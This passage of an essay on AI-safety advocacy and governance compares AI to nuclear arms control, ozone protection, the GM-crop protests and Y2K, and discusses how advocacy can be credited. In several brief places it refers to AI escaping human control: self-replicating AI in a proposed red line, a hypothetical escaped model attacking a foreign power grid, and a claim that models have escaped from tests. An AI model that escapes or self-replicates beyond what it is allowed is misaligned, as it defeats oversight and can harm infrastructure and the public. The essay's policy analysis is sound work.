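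The hardest problem in banning nuclear tests was that an underground explosion can look like a small earthquake. The United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites, and the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested putting sealed, automatic earthquake detectors on each other's territory. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President Kennedy three such stations and two or three inspections a year. American negotiators wanted at least seven inspections, and the two sides never agreed on a number.

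The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to ban nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, which each could detect from outside the other's borders. Underground tests remained legal, and the two countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

The Pugwash meetings probably helped mainly by giving advisers in both countries a shared understanding of the technical problem before their leaders were ready to make a deal. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista credits contacts between scientists with influencing Soviet policy. But the Cuban Missile Crisis had also frightened both leaders, parents were alarmed by radioactive fallout in milk, and the treaty did not include the Pugwash scientists' detectors.

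Chinese and Western AI researchers have held similar meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, since 2023. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed "red lines", including one against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. As with nuclear tests, governments may find it easiest to start with what they can detect from outside, such as very large data centers.

### The Montreal Protocol

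The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is the most successful of these precedents. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the protocol, which called for halving the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main gases responsible. They signed before scientists had confirmed the cause of the ozone loss. Governments later strengthened the agreement, and rich countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996.

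Substitutes for CFCs made international agreement much easier. DuPont, the largest producer, had fought regulation for years, but in 1986 it accepted the need for international limits, and it stood to profit from selling replacements. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help with the cost.

The agreement also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that refused to join. Countries that stayed out therefore lost customers, whereas a country that refuses to stop in an arms race gains an advantage. "Chips for Peace", one of the proposals Hatz reviews, would apply this idea to AI. Members would regulate frontier development, share its benefits and restrict the supply of chips and other essential inputs to non-members.

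Anyone with the right instruments can detect cheating on CFCs, because the gases mix into the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that the level of one banned gas was falling too slowly, and later traced much of the excess to eastern China. Emissions dropped after China cracked down. AI development leaves no comparable trace in the air. Companies also have no substitute for superintelligence that offers all the same benefits, although some advocates think narrower systems could provide most of them.

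### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments have held four main AI summits since 2023. None produced a binding agreement.

| Summit | What participants agreed | Who refused | Place of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A declaration by 28 countries and the EU | No leading AI power; the US and China both signed | Central; the declaration mentioned "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
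| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety promises from 16 companies; a ministers' statement from 27 countries and the EU | China did not sign the ministers' statement | Still prominent, alongside innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, with about 60 signatories | The US and Britain | Marginal |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A voluntary declaration by more than 80 countries | No leading AI power; the US and China both endorsed it | Marginal, behind access to AI and economic growth |

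The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government complained that the statement was vague about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Both refusals set back advocates who hoped the summits would lead to a treaty. In Seoul, companies had promised to define which risks would be severe enough to stop them from releasing a model, but the Paris summit did little to hold them to that promise.

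By the New Delhi summit, far more countries were signing declarations, but they agreed on less about catastrophic risk. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still endorse the declaration because it was voluntary.

### Appeals to the G7 and the United Nations

In June 2026 the heads of leading AI companies urged the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, to form a US-led alliance on AI rules. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed it at a private lunch with Trump and other leaders. *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the head of OpenAI also joined the appeal. Canada was in favor, but the leaders made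 no binding decision. Such an alliance might agree on testing standards quickly, but China would have little reason to accept rules written by an alliance its rival leads.

On September 23 Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman addressed the UN Security Council, of which China is a permanent member. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Amodei asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons and to find ways to verify which models are capable of it. He also wanted common standards for testing and for dealing with misuse and loss of control. Both men said no single company or country should hold all the power of AI.

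Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the executives were right and Britain would seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Kratsios replied that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to "constrain it with new global governance structure". The United States can veto any binding resolution in the Council, so his answer ruled one out for now.

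Smaller powers have tried to go ahead anyway. The day before the Council met, the Dutch government published the call for control of frontier models. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 21 countries and the European Commission backed it, and that they wanted mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) traces the wider effort to text messages and meetings among the leaders of Norway, Canada, France and Finland. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits.

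Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the leaders' speeches at the UN but asked for practical solutions, which were slow to come. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on November 9, opens by affirming a "common responsibility" to build AI that is safe and widely available. Nine days later Carney was still calling the lack of global governance an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026).

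Few of these countries have frontier developers to restrain, but some have other leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the European Union can bar a model from its very large market. Using this leverage against American companies would risk retaliation from the US government.

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have agreed to talk about AI but not to limit its development. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) says fears of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs.

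The visit ended with plans for a channel to communicate about AI incidents and for talks in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House said the leaders had also agreed to use its own name for AI, "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). A "superintelligence dialogue" between the two governments is therefore not necessarily about the far more capable systems that advocates want to ban.

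Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, Bessent announced an understanding that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This is broader than the 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the new understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding also places no limit on how capable a model either country may train. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

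The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, weeks before they agreed on the test ban. The hotline gave leaders a way to find out quickly whether an alarming event was deliberate, though it removed no weapons. An AI channel could do the same if, for example, an escaped American model broke into a Chinese power company's systems. The Chinese government would still have to decide whether to believe the American explanation. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

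### Testing the nuclear analogy

At the Security Council, the French foreign minister compared AI to the atom and said that countries must now regulate it as they had regulated nuclear technology. Researchers often make the same comparison. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, covering the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. She found general agreement that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has many uses besides weapons, though military AI could lead to one.

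She argues that the analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It provides concepts such as deterrence and lessons from approaches that failed, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. That last effect can hurt advocates of restraint as well as help them, because nuclear history includes the Manhattan Project as well as the Baruch Plan, and some politicians have called for an AI Manhattan Project.

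To verify nuclear agreements, inspectors can measure radioactive material, seal containers and compare a plant's records with its stocks. They can still miss secret sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a large weapons program in Iraq that earlier inspections had missed. AI chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation, and a thief can copy a trained model onto a disk. Mauricio Baker thinks verification could become about as manageable as in nuclear arms control if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early. That seems plausible for large training runs, but much less so for a stolen model run in secret.

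In 1946 the US government owned its bombs and the material in them, so Truman could offer to give them up. Private companies own most frontier models. A president who promised to stop the development of these models would probably need a law to make the companies comply, and a formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Private ownership helps advocates in one way, because executives, unlike Groves's scientists, can publicly ask for rules that their own government opposes, as Amodei and Altman did.

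Civilian services don't depend on nuclear weapons, so the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty could offer countries help with nuclear power in return for giving up weapons. With AI, a model that helps engineers find and fix flaws in a company's software may also be usable for attacking a power grid. One of the reviewed works concludes from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty that limits work best when inspectors can tell permitted systems from forbidden ones. A ban on the most capable models would also mean giving up any medical or economic benefits that only those models could provide.

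The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons in 1946, and four countries had tested them by 1963. Frontier AI is similarly concentrated, mostly in a few companies in two countries, which makes an agreement more feasible now than it may be later. But many more people can obtain an AI model than a warhead, especially if the developer lets anyone download it. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, compares AI risk to a disease instead of a weapon. Rival governments have reason to warn each other about an outbreak because a virus can infect people in both countries.

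The atomic scientists could also point to Hiroshima, while risk-focused advocates have no comparable disaster to cite. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress toward global rules may be politically possible only in a crisis. Agreements followed the Cuban Missile Crisis and the discovery of the ozone hole within about two years, which supports that view. But the Baruch Plan failed less than 18 months after Hiroshima. A crisis can make leaders want an agreement, but they still need terms that each side can accept and check.

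## Judging whether the advocacy worked

Advocacy groups usually report how many meetings they held and how many signatures they collected. Donors and critics would rather know what changed as a result. Advocates who claim success may mean any of four things:

- People pay more attention to the danger.
- A law or treaty contains words the advocates wanted.
- Companies, laboratories or governments behave differently.
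- A catastrophe has become less likely.

Attention is the easiest result to attribute to advocacy because it often follows a single event within hours. Jacob Coxon's resignation posts, for example, reached more than 100 million people overnight. Attention is still hard to measure precisely. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimated that about 300 people attended an AI protest in London at its peak, while one of the organizers claimed 500 for the whole day, including an assembly.

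Legal text is harder to attribute because legislators, their staff, several lobby groups and a governor may all have wanted the same clause, and each can honestly claim credit for it. But drafts survive, so an outsider can at least see when the words appeared. Changes in conduct leave fewer public records, and a company that publishes a safety plan after a law requires one may have meant to publish it anyway.

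A reduction in danger is the hardest outcome to credit to anyone, because nobody can observe the probability of a catastrophe. A developer might obey every rule and still lose control of a model.

The uncertainty also compounds with each step. Suppose there is a 50% chance that advocates caused a clause to be adopted, a 50% chance that the clause then changed what companies did, and a 50% chance that the change made a disaster less likely. The chance that all three are true is 12.5%.

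### Methods of assigning credit

Dated drafts, letters and committee amendments can help trace a clause to its author. If an unusual phrase appears first in a group's proposal and later in a law, the group probably supplied it, though this doesn't explain why legislators accepted it.

Comparing similar places with and without a campaign can help show whether the advocacy worked, although campaigners prefer places where they expect to win.

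Both methods estimate what would have happened without the campaign. A campaign's contribution is the probability of the result with the campaign minus the probability without it. If a moratorium had an 80% chance with protests and a 40% chance without them, the protests added 40 percentage points. Treating the moratorium as certain because it happened would wrongly raise that figure to 60.

Specialists disagree about how systematically advocacy can be evaluated. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Teles and Schmitt call evaluating advocacy a form of "trained judgment" rather than a scientific method, because a campaign that seems to be failing may suddenly succeed. *Evaluation of public policy advocacy* (2014), a study of a business lobbying program in Tanzania, presents a more hopeful view that evaluators can assess outcomes well enough to learn from them.

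### One clause from start to finish

New York's RAISE Act requires large AI developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours. California's SB 53, which the final version of the RAISE Act otherwise follows closely, usually allows 15 days. Judging whether advocacy worked in this case requires knowing whether advocates won the shorter deadline and whether it makes anyone safer.

Comparing the drafts answers part of the first question. SB 1047, which advocates had sponsored, had a 72-hour reporting deadline, and so did the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it. Governor Hochul's counteroffer would presumably have brought in California's 15 days, so the legislators deserve credit for keeping the 72-hour deadline. It is less clear who first suggested it, because 72 hours was already a common deadline for reporting computer break-ins. New York's financial regulator adopted it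 in 2017, and EU data protection law has used it since 2018.

The comparison with California helps a little, because both states had Democratic governors and were regulating the same companies. But New York's legislators were bargaining over a bill they had already passed, while California's were trying to avoid a second veto. That difference could explain New York's shorter deadline even if advocates worked equally hard in both states.

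An evaluator would next interview people on both sides of the bargain. If she concluded that the deadline had a 70% chance of entering the legal text with the advocates' campaign and a 30% chance without it, their contribution would be 40 percentage points.

She can't assess developers' conduct under the act until it takes effect on January 1, 2027. She could then compare how quickly developers report to the two states and ask whether they had to change their procedures. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the deadline makes them report sooner.

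The extra 12 days prevent a disaster only if the incident is still containable and someone can contain it. The act doesn't let New York's officials shut a model down, so they would have to persuade the developer or alert the federal government. If the chance of such a case arising over ten years is 2%, the chance that the advocates' work on the deadline prevents a disaster is

*0.4 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.004, or 1 in 250.*

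If the 2% should be 0.02%, the answer is 1 in 25,000. All of these numbers are invented. Interviews could refine the 40 points, and compliance records could refine the 50%, but well-informed people could still disagree about the 2% by a factor of a hundred.

### Harrison's estimates for protest

Harrison's *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023) estimated how much protest, including open letters and other public advocacy, had contributed to past restraints on technology. It expresses these contributions as percentage points added to the probability of restraint, not as shares of the credit.

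| Restraint | Contribution of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Particular British emissions cuts, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment on reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth | 30–60 |
| Europe's pause on new genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move toward a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a British experiment related to SCoPEx | 10–30 |
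| Germany's exit from nuclear power, 2011 to 2023 | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| The nuclear treaties that followed Reagan's shift | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan's surrender of nuclear weapons, early 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons, late 1960s | 1–15 |
| Stricter international limits on CFCs, from 1990 | 1–10 |

Harrison spent two to four hours reading about each case, then set the ranges by judgment rather than from a formula or data set. Another careful reader could therefore arrive at quite different ones.

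The SCoPEx estimate is based largely on timing. Environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of northern Europe, sent a letter demanding that Harvard cancel a test flight in Sweden, and about a month later an advisory committee put the flight on hold. Harrison, who spent a few hours on the research, dates the letter to February 2022, a year too late. The estimate for SPICE is lower because the project's lead scientist gave another reason for canceling it, a conflict of interest over a patent.

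Harrison looked for technologies that had been restrained and had also attracted protest. Such cases can show that protest sometimes works, but not how often, because they leave out the protests that failed. Harrison, who has taken part in AI protests, discloses this and invites corrections.

### Genetically modified crops

The estimate for genetically modified (GM) crops is based on more research. Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours researching *Go Mobilize Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI* and surveyed six historians.

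In the mid-1980s few Europeans knew what genetic modification was. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. From 1997 many governments banned crops that the EU had approved. Friends of the Earth pressed supermarkets to stop selling GM food, and the big chains had stopped by the spring of 1999. In June of that year, five governments refused to approve any more GM crops, and new approvals stopped for several years.

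Some of the causes had nothing to do with protesters. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably killed people, which made official assurances about food harder to believe. The cloning of Dolly the sheep made headlines in February 1997. Green parties held office in several countries, and the EU's rules allowed a few governments to block decisions that all the others supported.

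The same companies sold GM seed in the United States, where farmers were growing more than 70 million hectares of GM crops a year by 2018, compared with about 0.1 million in Europe. But the United States had no mad cow scandal in the 1990s and no Greens in the cabinet, so protest can't explain the whole gap. Thirty to fifty points is a sensible range for a campaign that mattered a great deal alongside other causes, though 20 or 60 would be about as easy to defend.

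The GM protesters did very well by the first three standards. They got the public's attention, changed the law, and changed what farmers planted and shops sold. But they probably did not reduce any serious danger, because the scientific consensus is that GM crops are safe. Harrison agreed with a reader that Europe had regulated the crops too heavily.

### Six fields compared

| Field | Warning | Demand | What advocates won | How long it took | Was the fear founded? |
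|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | An arms race and devastated cities (1945) | International control; later a test ban and a freeze | A civilian commission, a partial test ban, a treaty abolishing medium-range missiles | 1, 18 and 42 years | The arms race came; nuclear war between the powers has not |
| Recombinant DNA | Altered bacteria could spread disease (1971–74) | A halt to two types of experiment | The halt, then federal guidelines | Almost at once; two years for the guidelines | Apparently not; no disaster followed |
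| Nanotechnology | Self-copying machines could consume the living world (1986) | Giving up some research | No limits on such machines; British advice to study toxic particles | 18 years, for the advice | Not so far; nobody has built one |
| Pathogen research | A laboratory accident could start a pandemic (2011–14) | A pause until someone had assessed the risks | A US funding pause, case-by-case review, then a second suspension of funding (May 2025) and a ban (July 2026) | Three months for the pause; almost 11 years for the second suspension and 12 for the ban | Accidents happen; whether one caused Covid-19 is disputed |
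| Ozone | Spray-can and refrigerator gases would thin the ozone layer (1974) | Limits on the gases | A treaty, then an end to nearly all production in rich countries | 13 and 22 years | Yes |
| AI | AI could kill very many people or escape human control (2014 onward) | Anything from published safety plans to a ban on superintelligence | Disclosure laws in California and New York; binding duties in the EU | About 2.5 years from the 2023 pause letter to SB 53 | Models have escaped from tests; no catastrophe has happened |

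The durations depend on the starting date chosen. SB 53 took 11 years if counted from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* instead of the pause letter. "What advocates won" also gives advocates too much credit, since it lists what happened after they asked, whether or not they caused it. The missile treaty, for example, also depended on Mikhail Gorbachev.

### When nothing happens

A precaution that works has the same visible result as one that nobody needed. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that could be because of arms control, deterrence, or luck.

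To tell whether precautions prevented a harm or the danger was small to begin with, an investigator has to find something the two explanations predict differently. If precautions prevented the harm, it should be more common where people took fewer of them, or after they stopped. When the NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA, far more laboratories took up the work and no epidemic followed. That is decent evidence that the original danger was small, although the laboratories kept some safeguards.

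### The year 2000 bug

The year 2000 computer bug, or Y2K, allowed many more comparisons. Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read 00 as 1900. In the late 1990s, predictions ranged from invoice errors to the collapse of civilization. Americans spent an estimated $100 billion on preparations and the world perhaps $500 billion, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. On January 1, 2000, people reported hundreds of faults, but there was no serious disruption.

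In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and many small businesses and schools in richer countries did nothing, yet they had few problems. He thinks people should have waited to see what broke and then fixed it, except in the most critical systems.

In *Y2K aftermath*, Guenier (2000) compared Y2K spending to fire insurance. He ran Taskforce 2000, a British group that had urged companies to prepare, and he thought those that hadn't prepared were simply lucky. The comparison works for one company, which could escape trouble by luck, but it works poorly for thousands, because if that many unprepared companies escape trouble, the risk was probably low.

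*What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) offers a better defense. Thomas, who led Deloitte's international work on the bug, argues that the latecomers benefited from everyone else's repairs, since suppliers had corrected their products and repair tools had become cheap. Italy also did more than its reputation suggests, spending about $97 per telephone line in 1999, compared with $195 in the United States.

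Thomas also lists faults that mattered. When a Swedish nuclear utility set its computers' clocks forward in 1998, the computers shut down the reactor. After the actual date change, software in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. More than 150 women got wrong test results, and some at high risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome were told they needed no further tests.

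Some failures never became public. Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said that many people abroad were too embarrassed to mention theirs, according to the Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. But nobody could have hidden a national power cut. The Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds* reported that in September 1999 his committee was particularly concerned about breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy. People could check that prediction, and it turned out to be wrong.

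Much of the evidence was available before 1 January 2000. *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999) describes a survey of computer systems across Cambridge University, from hospital equipment to college kitchens. Some needed repair or replacement, but none of the bugs would have seriously disrupted the university if staff had ignored them until January. In July 1998 Anderson put the chance of serious national disruption at roughly 5%. He also noticed that British companies were spending heavily while Korean and Czech companies with similar equipment did nothing, and concluded that "they could not both be right". Late in 1999, tests lowered the predicted failure rate of chips built into other equipment from 2–3% to 0.001%.

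Representative Stephen Horn argued that federal Y2K spending could not have been wasteful, because private companies had also spent heavily and their boards would not have allowed waste (*U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K*, Computerworld's 2000 account of his committee's last hearing). Quiggin's article explains why that doesn't follow. A manager who skipped the repairs risked blame and a lawsuit if anything failed, but nobody was going to sue a manager for being too careful. Private companies and governments could therefore overspend for the same reason.

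The Y2K bug was real and repairing critical systems was worthwhile, but the predictions of collapse were wrong and much of the work on minor equipment was probably unnecessary. Nobody knows how much of it was unnecessary, because governments had little interest in finding out. Australia's effort cost an estimated A$12 billion, but the official report on it was 17 pages long. The Senate committee called the spending justified because the threat had looked so serious in 1998 and early 1999. That is a fair defense of the decision to prepare, but it doesn't show that the preparations prevented much.

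The same methods could test some claims about AI. Investigators could compare how often models escape at developers with strict test environments and at those with lax ones, as Quiggin compared countries. Advocates could also publish dated predictions, as the Senate committee did, stating which incidents they expect if a particular rule fails to pass. If lax developers went years without an escape while their models grew much more capable, the case for strict containment rules would weaken. Claims about extinction can't be tested by comparison, because there is no second, unprepared world to serve as Italy did in Quiggin's study.
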